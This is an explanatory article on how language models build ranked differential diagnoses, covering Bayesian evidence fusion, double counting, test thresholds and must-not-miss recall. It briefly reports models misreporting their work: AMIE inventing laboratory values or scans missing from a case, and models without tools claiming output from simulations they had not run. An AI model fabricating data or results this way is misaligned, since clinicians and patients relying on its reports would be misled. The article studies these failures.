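# Differential diagnosis by language models: ranking, must-not-miss diseases and false confidence

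## What is a differential diagnosis, and what does a model build it from?

A differential diagnosis, or differential, is a list of the diseases that could explain a patient's findings, usually in order of likelihood. Doctors make one for almost any patient whose illness is not immediately obvious, and they reorder it as test results come in. Since about 2023, researchers and doctors have also asked large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to write the list from a patient's record.

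One patient came to the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston with a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that had travelled to the lungs. The patient improved, then got worse, and the medical team suspected that the medication was not working. The record also mentioned lupus, a disease in which the immune system attacks the body's own tissues. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* carried this outline of the case, which comes from a comparison of OpenAI's model o1 with doctors by Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*. A doctor taking stock at that point might write something like this:

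1. A new or growing clot, because the blood thinner is failing
2. Failure of the right side of the heart under the strain of the first clot
3. Pneumonia
4. Internal bleeding from the blood thinner
5. Inflammation of the heart, from lupus

The cause turned out to be the heart inflammation, which the model had suggested. The order of the list matters because it affects what the doctor does next. A doctor who believes the top entry will scan the lungs again and perhaps increase the dose of blood thinner. The higher dose does nothing for an inflamed heart and, if the inflammation is in the sac around the heart, makes bleeding into that sac more likely. Leaving heart inflammation off the list would be worse, because doctors don't test for a disease they haven't considered.

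Internal bleeding is fourth on the list, but a doctor would check for it almost at once because it can kill within hours and a blood count is quick and cheap. It is a must-not-miss diagnosis (some papers write "cannot-miss"), a disease that a doctor must consider even when it is unlikely, because missing it can kill or disable the patient. Other examples are stroke, heart attack, a tear in the aorta, meningitis and sepsis. The most likely disease is often not the most urgent one, and a single numbered list can show only one order. Whether an unlikely but dangerous disease belongs on the list depends on its test threshold, the probability above which it is worth investigating, given the cost and risks of testing and the harm of missing the disease.

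Emergency doctors prioritise mostly by urgency. The *Multi-Organizational Letter Regarding AHRQ Report on Diagnostic Errors in the Emergency Department* (2022), from the main US organisations in the specialty, describes their work as "less about arriving at the final diagnosis" than about finding and treating whatever threatens life. Once the doctor has ruled out the life-threatening causes, a patient may properly go home with a diagnosis of "chest pain", which is only a symptom.

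### How often diagnosis goes wrong

The letter protested against a systematic review of diagnostic errors in emergency departments, which a Johns Hopkins team had prepared for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ). Newman-Toker and Robinson (2022) replied to emergency physicians on the team's behalf and restated its estimates: 5.7% of patients receive a wrong diagnosis, 2.0% suffer an adverse event as a result and 0.3% suffer serious harm. The team scaled up its estimates to the roughly 130 million emergency visits in the US each year and arrived at 7.4 million errors and some 250,000 deaths.

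Most of the objections concern where those rates came from. The 5.7% is a weighted average from two hospitals, one in Tenerife with a rate of 4.1% and one in Switzerland with 12.3%. The letter's signatories pointed out that Spain had no residency training in emergency medicine until 2011 and that Switzerland still had none. *An Incorrect Report on Emergency Department Diagnostic Errors* (2023), which is not a neutral source because it appeared in ACEP Now, the magazine of the American College of Emergency Physicians, adds that the Tenerife researchers picked half of their 500 patients because they had come back within 72 hours, and that only 2% of the patients had a CT scan.

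The way errors were counted was a worse problem. The error rate included any diagnosis in Tenerife that had changed by follow-up, and the Swiss researchers had described their own measure as discrepancy, not error. If "chest pain" on Monday becomes "spasm of the oesophagus" on Thursday, the first diagnosis was early and may not have been wrong. Another Swiss group explicitly counts discrepancies in *Diagnostic Discrepancies Between Emergency Department Assessment and Internal Medicine Discharge Diagnosis* (2026), on the ground that "error" is too hard to define. The letter's signatories also objected to the use of malpractice claims as evidence that some 90% of errors come from faulty thinking. Such claims give a number of alleged failures but no total from which to calculate a rate.

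The estimate of deaths is based on one patient who died in a small Canadian study. According to ACEP Now's *Report on ED Diagnostic Errors Sparks Controversy* (2023), the statistical uncertainty in that estimate ranges from 0.005% to 1.1% of visits, or 6,500 to 1.4 million deaths a year. The review team judged this interval "implausibly wide" and gave its own narrower range, 0.1% to 0.4%, in the summary.

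Mark Graber, a peer reviewer who has studied diagnostic error for more than 25 years, defended the review, telling ACEP Now that few good studies exist and that the team had been honest about which ones it used. Newman-Toker and Robinson conceded that the literature is imperfect, but pointed to how much accuracy varies between hospitals, diseases and symptoms as a sign that it could improve. That argument is stronger because it doesn't depend on the national total. The review's lead researcher later estimated that diagnostic error causes 795,000 deaths and permanent disabilities a year across all US health care. Earlier estimates had ranged from 40,000 to 4 million, according to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Report Highlights Public Health Impact of Serious Harms From Diagnostic Error*. Misdiagnosis is clearly common enough to matter, but nobody has a trustworthy count of the deaths it causes.

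### Notes, vital signs and laboratory results

A patient's record holds three main kinds of evidence, or signals. In the notes, nurses and doctors record the patient's story, the physical examination and their own reasoning. Vital signs are bedside measurements such as heart rate, blood pressure, breathing rate, temperature and oxygen saturation. Laboratory results come from blood, urine and other samples. The models in these studies accepted only text, so a person or a program first had to turn all of this into words and digits.

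*Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), the preprint of the Boston study, lists the information the model received at each stage of care. At triage, where a nurse decides how soon a doctor must see the patient, the model received age, sex, main complaint, the nurse's note, an urgency score, the means of arrival, the first vital signs and a presumptive diagnosis. By the end of the emergency visit, the text also included the doctor's history and examination, laboratory results, written reports of scans and a passage headed "medical decision making". The admission text added the ward team's notes, with their assessment and plan. The physicians who competed with the model had the same texts, which keeps the comparison fair, but at the later stages neither was diagnosing from scratch because the texts contained other doctors'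 conclusions.

Notes need the least conversion, though their shorthand can be ambiguous. "PE", for example, can mean pulmonary embolism or physical examination. Vital signs need to be recorded with the time and circumstances of the measurement. A heart rate of 118 is worrying if it was 82 an hour ago but reassuring if it was 150, and an oxygen saturation of 94% is more worrying in a patient on six litres of oxygen a minute than in one breathing room air.

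Laboratory results need even more context, because a number alone doesn't show its unit, the normal range or how the sample was handled. In one of the published cases in the preprint, a patient's blood ammonia was 90 µmol per litre, with a reference range (the span of values normal for that laboratory) of 12 to 48. Repeat measurements stayed high and peaked at 107. If the text said only "ammonia 90", the unit would be unclear. Some laboratories report ammonia in micrograms per decilitre, and 90 of those is about 53 µmol per litre, barely above normal. According to the case report, staff must also draw the sample without a tourniquet, keep it on ice and send it at once, or the result may be falsely high.

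For the patient with lupus, an invented but workable line of input might be: "14:10, heart rate 118 per minute (92 at 09:30); oxygen saturation 93% on 2 litres per minute; troponin 60 ng/L (reference: below 14); ultrasound of the heart not yet done." The last item is included because the model cannot tell why a result is missing if the text doesn't mention the test. The doctor may have seen no need for it, the sample may still be in the laboratory, or someone may have forgotten.

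Models can also make up information that is missing from a case. In *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*, McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025) tested AMIE, a Google model tuned for diagnosis. In a pilot, they found that it could invent laboratory values or scans when clinicians asked about ones the case didn't include, and they then warned clinicians not to ask such questions. AMIE received only the main text of each case report, which mentioned some laboratory values but left out the tables and images that the doctors in the study could see. The researchers thought the best way to present tables to a model still needed to be tested.

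### What the model does with the text

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From all the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one and appends it, and the process repeats. The model has been trained on a very large body of text, including medical writing, so its continuation of a case history tends to resemble what a knowledgeable person would write. Reasoning models such as o1 produce a long stretch of working in the same way before they answer. Because the model computes probabilities of tokens, it can rank diseases without calculating how probable each one is, for instance by Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence. A disease may be listed first because the working before it supports that diagnosis, or because lists about similar patients usually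 start with it.

The published outputs fit this description. The earlier version of o1, o1-preview, put the heading "Differential Diagnosis (Ranked by Probability)" over lists that contain no probabilities. McDuff and colleagues asked AMIE for the ten most likely diagnoses, one per line, but also told it to "try to cover many unique possibilities", which conflicts with ranking by likelihood. Their sample answer lists ten diagnoses without any figures, starting with Sézary syndrome, a rare lymphoma. The order may still be good, but only a comparison with real diagnoses can show that. If a user asks for percentages, the model generates them by the same process. Calibration is how closely those percentages match how often the diseases turn out to be present.

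### How researchers score a list

The simplest measure is top-*k* accuracy, the share of cases in which the correct diagnosis is among the first *k* entries in the list. Top-1 accuracy counts only the cases in which the correct diagnosis is listed first.

Three lists that o1-preview wrote for clinicopathological conference (CPC) cases, difficult published cases with a confirmed diagnosis from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM), make a small example. In two of them the correct disease came first. In the other the patient had an infection with the bacterium *Erysipelothrix*, and the model's list ran: anthrax, tularaemia, *Erysipelothrix*. Top-1 accuracy over the three is 2/3, or 67%, and top-3 accuracy is 100%. (The researchers chose these cases because o1-preview had solved them and the older GPT-4 had not, so the percentages illustrate only the arithmetic.)

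A longer list is more likely to include the right diagnosis. Fritz, Kleinhans and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of medical decision support systems (DDX generators) using real medical cases*, found that Isabel, an older diagnosis program, listed the right diagnosis in 68% of 50 NEJM cases. AMIE did so in 59% of 302 cases. But Isabel may list up to 100 diseases, while AMIE's score allows only ten, so these figures don't show that Isabel is better.

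Top-*k* accuracy also treats a near miss as a plain failure. The Bond score, which goes back to Bond, Schwartz and colleagues (2012), in *Differential Diagnosis Generators*, gives partial credit:

| Score | What the list contains |
|---|---|
| 5 | The correct diagnosis |
| 4 | Something very close, but not an exact match |
| 3 | Something closely related that might have helped |
| 2 | Something related, but unlikely to help |
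| 0 (1 in some studies) | Nothing close to the correct diagnosis |

For the *Erysipelothrix* patient, o1-preview's list scored 5 even though anthrax came first, because the order of the list does not affect the score. GPT-4 listed several other bacterial skin infections and scored 3.

Reported accuracy depends heavily on the scoring rule, so it is hard to interpret without knowing which rule was used. On 143 CPC cases, Brodeur and colleagues found the correct diagnosis first in 52% of o1-preview's lists and somewhere in the list in 78.3%. When they also counted very close or potentially helpful entries, the figure was 97.9%. Scores also depend on the graders' judgment. Two physicians gave the same score in 84% of those cases, but for only 54% of the lists for real emergency patients, whose records are messier and whose final diagnoses are often less clear.

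Neither measure shows whether a list omits a dangerous disease. A list can have the correct disease in first place, score 5, and still leave out an aortic tear that a careful doctor would have ruled out first. For one set of teaching cases, Brodeur and colleagues therefore measured what share of the "cannot-miss" diagnoses, which an earlier study had specified, appeared in the list at triage. Decisions in an emergency department are also often about who needs care first, where the patient should go and what to do immediately, and accuracy against the final diagnosis does not capture that. Emergency physicians had made this criticism of the AHRQ review, and Brodeur and colleagues accept it.

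### Before language models

Robert Ledley and Lee Lusted started the field in 1959 with an article in *Science* that described medical reasoning in terms of logic, probability and the value of outcomes, and proposed hard cases as the test for a diagnostic computer. Programs for particular problems followed in the 1970s, including one for acute abdominal pain and MYCIN for infections, and then "diagnosis generators" that covered general medicine. Berner, Webster and colleagues (1994), in *Performance of four computer-based diagnostic systems*, tested four of these on 105 difficult cases and found that none was best on every measure. When Bond's team tested four in 2012, Isabel and DXplain scored highest, with an average of 3.45 out of 5. The review *The Effectiveness of Electronic Differential Diagnoses (DDX) Generators* (2016) collected studies in which such programs put the correct diagnosis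 first in 23% to 28% of cases and in the top ten in 44% to 78%. People had to enter the findings by hand, using each developer's own vocabulary in Berner's study, and medical students did this work in Bond's. Language models don't need this step because they accept a note as the doctor wrote it. Bond's team included only programs that ranked or flagged the critical diagnoses a doctor must consider or eliminate, and Isabel marks dangerous diseases in red, so a reader sees urgency and likelihood separately. The sample lists from o1-preview and AMIE lack this useful distinction, because they give diagnoses in a single order without marking the dangerous ones.

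## How should notes, vitals and labs be combined into one ranking?

A sentence in a nurse's note, a blood pressure and a blood test come in different forms, but a doctor can ask the same question of each: how often would this finding occur with each of the possible diseases? Bayes' rule uses the answers to revise the probabilities. It starts from the pretest probability of each disease, which is its probability before the doctor takes the finding into account, and multiplies it by the likelihood, the probability of the finding in a patient who has that disease. Dividing each product by the sum of all the products makes the results add up to 100%. For a disease *d* and a finding *e*, with the sum running over every disease *j* on the list:

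P(*d* | *e*) = (P(*d*) × P(*e* | *d*)) / Σ (P(*j*) × P(*e* | *j*))

The result is the post-test probability, which becomes the pretest probability for the next finding. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) gives this sequential form, which requires the findings to be independent of one another among patients with the same disease. If, among patients with an aortic tear, those with back pain are more likely to have unequal blood pressures in the arms, simple multiplication gives the wrong answer.

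### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A patient has chest pain, and the doctor considers muscular pain, acid reflux, acute coronary syndrome (a heart attack or the threat of one), pulmonary embolism and aortic dissection (a tear in the wall of the aorta). In the note, the patient reports sudden pain going through to the back. The vital signs include a fast pulse and unequal blood pressures in the two arms. The first troponin, a blood marker of heart muscle damage, is normal.

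| Disease | Pretest probability | Likelihood of the note | Likelihood of the vitals | Likelihood of the normal troponin | Post-test probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muscular pain | 60% | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 22.6% |
| Reflux | 23% | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 8.7% |
| Acute coronary syndrome | 12% | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 11.5% |
| Pulmonary embolism | 4% | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 5.4% |
| Aortic dissection | 1% | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 51.9% |

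For dissection the product is 0.01 × 0.60 × 0.30 × 0.75 = 0.00135. The five products add up to about 0.0026, so the final probability of dissection is about 52%. The note raises it from 1% to 9%, and the vital signs raise it to 52%. The normal troponin barely changes it, because a normal result is common in dissection, but it lowers the probability of acute coronary syndrome from 17.5% to 11.5%. Embolism ends at about 5.4%, slightly above where it started, and whether it stays on the list depends on its test threshold.

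Only the ratios between the likelihoods matter. The odds of dissection against muscular pain start at 1 to 60. Multiplying them by the likelihood ratios for the note (0.60 / 0.05 = 12), the vital signs (15) and the troponin (about 0.77) gives 2.3 to 1. Teachers of medical statistics often use natural frequencies instead ("of 1,000 patients, 10 have the disease"), but these may suit a series of tests less well. Schulz, Wegwarth and Giese (2025) therefore tried odds and likelihood ratios with medical and psychology students in *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks*.

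The calculation also assumes that the patient has exactly one of the five diseases, but patients can have two, like the lupus patient with both a lung clot and an inflamed heart. A disease missing from the list effectively has a pretest probability of zero, which no finding can raise.

### Counting the same finding twice

Suppose the doctor writes "pulse fast, arm pressures unequal" in the note, which repeats the vitals table and adds no new information about the patient. A reader who treats this sentence as new evidence multiplies by the vitals column again, which raises the probability of dissection from 52% to about 91% and lowers that of embolism from 5.4% to about 1.6%.

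The mistake is in the likelihood used for the second mention. For two findings, the correct product is P(*e*₁ | *d*) × P(*e*₂ | *e*₁, *d*), where the second term is the probability of the second finding given both the disease and the first finding. If the note copies the table, that probability is 1 for every disease, so the copy changes nothing. Using 0.30 for dissection and 0.02 for muscular pain a second time treats the copy as a new, independent measurement.

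Dependent evidence produces false confidence when it is counted as independent. Each extra copy of a finding multiplies the odds by the same factor, so a few copies can push almost any leading diagnosis close to certainty. The copies also share their mistakes. If the nurse used a badly fitting cuff on one arm, the vitals table and the note will both contain the wrong reading, and their agreement won't reveal the error.

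Most related findings in a record are only partly independent. If a doctor measures both arms again with another cuff and finds the same difference, that adds some evidence, but less than the first measurement did. If the repeat finding had an invented likelihood of 0.9 under dissection and 0.6 under every other diagnosis, the probability of dissection would rise from 52% to about 62%. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated such discounts exactly for an artificial case in which each report is right 65% of the time. Three agreeing reports from one source count as three independent reports if their errors are unrelated, 1.7 if the correlation between their errors is 0.3, 1.27 if it is 0.6, and one if the reports are copies.

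Findings in patients' records often partly overlap like this. Fever and a high white cell count can both reflect the same inflammation, and a fast pulse and low blood pressure can both come from the same bleeding. It is safer to group findings that share a cause and give the group one likelihood, as in the example, where the pulse and the arm pressures share one.

### Missing results, trends and old notes

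A test that nobody has done is different from a negative test. In the example, a missing troponin leaves the probability of acute coronary syndrome at 17.5%, while a normal one lowers it to 11.5%. Treating a missing result as normal would therefore cut that probability by a third without any evidence. The same applies to notes. "No leg swelling" is a finding, but a note that doesn't mention the legs may only mean that nobody examined them. A missing test can carry some information, since doctors order troponin more readily when they suspect a heart problem. But that suspicion usually comes from the same patient history the model is reading, so giving it much weight risks counting the same evidence twice.

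Ten hourly pulse readings of 118 are not ten independent findings. But a second normal troponin three hours after the first is stronger evidence against a heart attack than the first was, because damaged muscle has had more time to release the marker. Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, condensed each measurement into its latest value, minimum, maximum, median and number of readings. This keeps the text short but loses some information about the order of the readings. For example, pulses of 80, 100 and 118 produce the same summary as pulses of 100, 80 and 118.

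When signals conflict, Bayes' rule uses all of them, including any that don't fit the leading diagnosis, with likelihoods that allow for error. The 0.02 for muscular pain in the vitals column, for instance, has to cover faulty cuffs and patients whose arm pressures differ for a harmless reason. If one surprising measurement decides the ranking, someone should repeat it. Models may not discount weak evidence in this way. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) found no significant difference between a model's stated confidence after reliable and after unreliable evidence, and irrelevant evidence tended to lower its confidence. However, *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (Nazzal, 2026), which varied evidence strength, conflict and missing information in 45 invented cases, found that confidence was partly informative.

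Doctors also copy old notes forward, so a note dated June may say "on blood thinners" when that was true in March but no longer is. Notes mix observations with conclusions, too. If an earlier doctor wrote "burning pain after meals, likely reflux", the diagnosis of reflux mostly follows from the pain, and it adds evidence only to the extent that the doctor saw something they didn't record. The model's input therefore needs to show who observed each finding and when, and whether a later entry is an observation, a copy or an opinion.

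### Can models do the arithmetic?

A ranking can roughly follow Bayes' rule without numerical probabilities. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) calls for revisions that are in the right direction and about the right size, account for how common each disease is, and don't count related findings twice. A model gets the lowest score if it ignores important new evidence or revises its ranking in the wrong direction. Exact probabilities allow a more precise test, though, because researchers can measure how far off a model is.

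Filbry's team built a test from invented proteins. Each artificial world had eight protein classes and six possible experiments, with new names and probabilities, so no model could have memorised the answers. The models received all the priors and the information needed to calculate every likelihood. Without a reasoning stage, their final probability for the correct class was at least 30 percentage points lower than that of an exact Bayesian program. With reasoning switched on, newer models came close to the exact answer. In a harder version that required simulation, models without tools sometimes reported output from simulations they had not run. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the exact program once it could run Python code.

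When Filbry and colleagues asked for related probabilities in separate chats, the answers contradicted each other in more than half of the scenarios for most models and rules tested. Within one chat, contradictions fell to 10% of scenarios for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one in 30 for Gemma 4 31B, a smaller Google model. Someone who wants probabilities for five diseases should therefore ask for all five in one chat.

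A reasoning model with tools can now do the arithmetic with little difficulty. But a hospital record doesn't include priors and likelihoods, so the model has to supply them from what it learned in training. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* found near-perfect scores overall, and the remaining errors were mostly on questions that needed Bayesian reasoning or covered areas where the science is changing.

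### The probability experiment

In their Boston comparison of o1-preview with doctors, Brodeur and colleagues directly tested estimates of medical probabilities. They reused five primary care cases from an earlier study, in which 553 practitioners (290 residents, 202 attending physicians and 61 nurse practitioners or physician assistants) had estimated the probability of a disease before a test, after a positive result and after a negative one. An expert panel had set reference ranges from the medical literature. The researchers compared the practitioners' estimates with 100 answers per case from each of o1-preview and GPT-4.

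The preprint by Brodeur and colleagues gives figures for four of the cases. The table shows median estimates, in per cent, before the test and after a positive result.

| Case | Reference range | o1-preview | GPT-4 | Practitioners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 25–42 → 46–65 | 70 → 95 | 72 → 95 | 80 → 95 |
| Breast cancer | 0.2–0.3 → 3–9 | 0.3 → 2.8 | 1.4 → 7.8 | 5 → 50 |
| Cardiac ischaemia (poor blood supply to the heart) | 1–4.4 → 2–11 | 5 → 10.9 | 2.5 → 68.7 | 10 → 70 |
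| Urinary tract infection | 0–1 → 0–8.3 | 15 → 90 | 25.6 → 90 | 20 → 80 |

In the *Science* article, the researchers concluded that o1-preview did about as well as GPT-4, though it was modestly better overall and much better after testing in the ischaemia case. The clinicians' answers varied much more than either model's.

Converting the medians to odds shows roughly where the errors arose. For breast cancer, the midpoints of the reference ranges imply that a positive test multiplies the odds by about 25. The practitioners' medians imply a similar factor, 19, but they started from a probability some 20 times too high. O1-preview started from the right probability but raised it too little. GPT-4's final probability was inside the reference range because two errors cancelled out: its starting probability was more than five times too high, and it gave the test only about a quarter of its proper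 weight. A correct final probability is therefore weak evidence that the estimate was updated correctly.

The urinary case is the most worrying for clinical use because both models and most practitioners made the same mistake. The patient had bacteria in the urine without symptoms, which usually isn't an infection, but after a positive test every median estimate of the probability of infection was 80% or more. A doctor who consulted either model would have found that its estimate matched their own and probably prescribed an unnecessary antibiotic. The models did better after negative tests. In the pneumonia case they estimated a probability of 25% to 29%, while the practitioners' median was 50% and the reference range was 10% to 19%.

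The narrow spread of the models' estimates should count little in their favor. *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses*, the original comparison with GPT-4, reported that in the urinary case the model's median starting estimate was further from the truth than the practitioners' (26% against 20%), but its average error was smaller (26.2 points against 32.2). The practitioners' average error was probably larger because they disagreed with one another more. But more disagreement is to be expected among 553 separate people than among 100 repeated answers from GPT-4. Results from five cases and two models from 2023 and 2024 are also weak evidence about current systems.

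The probability a model states may differ from the one its decisions imply. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models for probabilities and decisions in separate chats, using diagnostic tasks from four medical settings. The decisions contained information about the true diagnosis that the stated probabilities left out, although the gap was small for the strongest models.

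### Do models count evidence twice?

Shao's team gave models six reports from two sources and told them how reliable the reports were and how strongly reports from the same source depended on each other. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol came within 0.001 of the exact probability in all but three of 5,952 answers. Weaker models gave repeated reports too much weight. When three copies from one source should have counted as one report, Claude Haiku 5.5 weighted them like 2.9 independent reports, Qwen2.5-32B like 3.4 and Gemma 3 27B like 5.5. GPT-6 Luna instead mostly stayed near the starting probability.

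Shao and colleagues found that telling models to count each source once can help or harm accuracy. It helped Haiku when the reports were copies. When the reports shared a source but erred independently, it made Haiku, Opus and Sol less accurate because they discarded good evidence. Two entries by one doctor in a patient's record may be copies or may come from separate examinations, so a blanket rule will sometimes be wrong. Hospital records also never state how strongly entries depend on each other. When the researchers replaced the exact figures with a verbal description of the dependence, Opus and Sol matched the full-information answer in only 319 and 435 of 998 cases, respectively. Some loss was unavoidable because the models no longer had all the information behind that answer.

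A model can recognise that two reports share a source and still count them as separate evidence. Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026), in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, tested this with publications from clinical trials. In one example, GPT-5.5 read a report of a migraine trial and then a later analysis of the same trial. It was right all ten times when asked directly which of two new papers came from an independent trial. But when asked in a separate chat to weigh the evidence, it counted the later analysis as independent support all five times. Two other sets of papers gave the same result. GPT-5.5 did treat all 45 exact repeats and empty updates correctly.

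That difference matters for hospital notes because doctors rarely restate vital signs word for word. Grouping the reports by trial and telling the model to combine them that way reduced GPT-5.5's error from four in five to none in two further sets, and the model still counted the independent trial. Two smaller models still made the error every time. The experiment covers only a few sets of trial reports, so it suggests a risk for patient records but doesn't measure it.

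Asking several models for a differential doesn't remove the problem either. In the genetics test, models from different companies gave identical wrong answers to the hardest questions. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) says more generally that agents sharing an underlying model, documents or tools may supply much less information than the same number of independent agents would.

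### Updating on real vital signs and laboratory results

Zeng and Zhang came closest to the clinical task. They took vital signs and laboratory results for 2,000 intensive-care patients from MIMIC-IV, a public database of de-identified records from Beth Israel Deaconess. At up to four points during the first day, models estimated the risk that a patient would need a ventilator within 24 hours. Because the models forecast only one event, the study tests how they update their estimates but not how they rank diseases. The main model, Qwen3-8B, is small and forecast little better than chance, which limits how far the results apply to stronger models.

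The researchers made the breathing measurements better or worse by matched amounts. Strong worsening raised the estimated risk by an average of 45 percentage points, while equally strong improvement lowered it by only 26. Part of this gap arises because a low estimate has more room to rise than to fall, but correcting for this did not remove the gap for moderate and strong changes. A model with this tendency would be slow to move a dangerous diagnosis down the ranking as the patient recovers. Redundant information left the estimate unchanged in 97% of cases, and exact repeats had a similarly small effect on GPT-5.5.

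The model's own earlier estimate had a much larger effect. Zeng and Zhang kept the patient's data fixed and changed only the previous risk estimate in the prompt. Raising it from 10% to 90% raised the new estimate by 26 points. Under Bayes' rule, an earlier estimate should have some influence when it adds information. But the summary of the patient's current state covered the previous 24 hours, so it already included the measurements that a real earlier estimate would have been based on. Combining the summary with the earlier estimate counts those measurements twice.

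In ordinary runs, showing the model its previous estimate made the new one less accurate in 46% of cases and more accurate in 30%. It reduced accuracy more often than it improved it for all eight models tested, the largest of which had 32 billion parameters. Warning the main model that its earlier assessment might be wrong or outdated slightly reduced that assessment's influence on the new estimate but increased the average error. A rule that accepted a revised estimate only when the breathing measurements had clearly moved in the same direction did better, but it accepted only 5.6% of revisions.

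Some developers therefore don't let the language model update the ranking. *MedClarify* (2026) notes that adding new facts to a case and asking again can produce inconsistent rankings between turns, and applies Bayes' rule to the list explicitly. In *MoBayes* (2026), the language model only turns the patient's words into findings and puts questions into plain language. A separate program stores the disease probabilities and updates them from a table of priors and likelihoods, giving less weight to uncertain findings. Doctors can inspect and correct that table, which they can't do with likelihoods inside a language model. But the table has a separate likelihood for each finding, so if the language model extracts "fast pulse" from the vitals and "racing heart" from the note as two findings, the program will still count them twice.

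## When does an unlikely disease belong on the list?

In the chest pain example, pulmonary embolism ended with a probability of 5.4%, the lowest of the five diseases. A doctor who kept only the four most likely diseases would drop it, although an embolism can kill. Whether that is a mistake depends on both its probability and how much an investigation helps a patient who has an embolism compared with how much it harms a patient who doesn't.

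### The test threshold

The American physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer turned this comparison into a formula in the 1970s. Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024), in *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making*, set it out using the costs of four outcomes: the doctor investigates or doesn't, and the patient has the disease or doesn't. Only two differences between those costs matter. B, the benefit of catching the disease, is how much worse it is to miss the disease than to investigate a patient who has it. C, the harm of needless testing, is how much worse it is to investigate a patient who doesn't have the disease than to leave that patient alone. If the disease has probability *p*, investigating is worthwhile when the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm:

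*p* × B > (1 − *p*) × C

Solving for *p* gives the test threshold:

*p* > C / (B + C)

Suppose C is 1 and B is 49. These numbers are invented, and only their ratio matters. The threshold is then 1/50, or 2%. At a probability of 5.4%, investigating for embolism has an expected benefit of 0.054 × 49, or about 2.6, and an expected harm of about 0.9, so embolism stays on the list even though it ranks last. At 1.6%, the benefit is about 0.8 and the harm about 1.0, so it drops off. The 1.6% figure came from counting the pulse and arm pressures twice, so that error would remove a dangerous disease that should have stayed on the list.

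The same rule explains why a doctor may do little about muscular pain with a probability of 22.6%. Confirming it with a scan gives the patient almost no benefit, so B is small and the threshold is high.

Doctors rarely have numbers for B and C, which mix death, discomfort, money and time. Nixon and colleagues think this is why few doctors use the formula, and they suggest rearranging it. The ratio (1 − *p*)/*p* gives how many times as bad under-treating must be as over-treating to justify acting. For the embolism it is about 18, so the doctor only has to judge whether missing an embolism is at least 18 times as bad as a needless scan. Nixon and colleagues apply the ratio to a healthy woman of 40 with bacteria in her urine but no symptoms, who has about a 6% chance of developing a symptomatic infection. To justify treatment, leaving her untreated would have to be 16 times as bad as giving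 her needless antibiotics. They judge that it isn't and recommend waiting, even though the probability is almost the same as for the embolism, where the sensible decision is to scan.

B and C also depend on the test's reliability and risks, which Pauker and Kassirer (1980) took into account in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*. Suppose a scan does each patient 0.5 units of harm. Treatment for embolism brings 55 units of benefit to a patient who has one and does 10 units of harm to a patient who doesn't. Doctors treat every patient with a positive scan and nobody with a negative one. If the scan detects 90% of embolisms, B is 0.9 × 55 − 0.5 = 49. If it gives a false positive in 5% of patients without an embolism, C is 0.5 + 0.05 × 10 = 1, which gives the 2% threshold again. If the false positive rate were 20%, C would rise to 2.5 and the threshold to 4.9%, and embolism would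 barely stay on the list.

Above an upper threshold, the doctor should treat without testing first. With the original scan, this threshold is 60%, because above that the embolisms the scan would miss matter more than the needless treatments it would prevent. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* applies the same two thresholds to tuberculosis, where tests are often imperfect.

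*Determinants of referral for suspected coronary artery disease*, an interview-based study of why doctors refer patients, extends the idea of an investigation to the whole diagnostic process, including the patient's history and examination. Asking about a swollen leg does almost no harm, so even a very small probability of embolism justifies the question. A disease can therefore belong on the list even when it is too unlikely to justify a scan.

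### Why top-k accuracy doesn't register the omission

If the patient with chest pain turns out to have an aortic dissection, a list gets the same score whether or not it includes embolism. Omitting embolism lowers the score only for patients who have an embolism, about 54 in every 1,000 patients like this.

Averaging over many patients doesn't solve the problem, because top-*k* accuracy weights diseases only by how common they are. Replacing embolism on the list with a slightly more common but harmless condition would raise top-five accuracy, and the patients with an embolism would go uninvestigated. *H-DDx* (2025), a framework for scoring differentials, also criticizes top-*k* accuracy for treating all errors as equally severe. It gives credit for near misses based on how closely two diseases are related in the standard international classification of diseases, but a closely related disease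 may be much less dangerous.

*Beyond Uncertainty Reduction* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how a program's rate of ranking the right disease first can barely change while it omits severe diseases much more often. The program, CaRDI, questions simulated patients and then gives a leading diagnosis and a set of alternatives. It uses one set of probabilities to choose the leading diagnosis and another to decide which alternatives to keep. In a test on 490 cases with a small language model, removing the second set lowered the rate at which CaRDI ranked the right disease first from 96.4% to 95.4%, but raised its rate of omitting severe diseases that belonged in the differential from 30% to 49%.

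### Measuring must-not-miss recall

A direct measure starts with a set of must-not-miss diseases for each case, which doctors should choose before seeing any answers. Must-not-miss recall is the share of that set that appears in the first *k* entries:

recall at *k* = (must-not-miss diseases in the first *k* entries) / (must-not-miss diseases in the case)

In the chest pain case, the must-not-miss set might be acute coronary syndrome, embolism and dissection. Ranked by likelihood, the list is dissection, muscular pain, acute coronary syndrome, reflux and embolism. Recall of the set is 1/3 after the first entry, 2/3 after the third and complete after the fifth. Moving acute coronary syndrome and embolism to second and third place would make recall complete after three entries without changing the top diagnosis.

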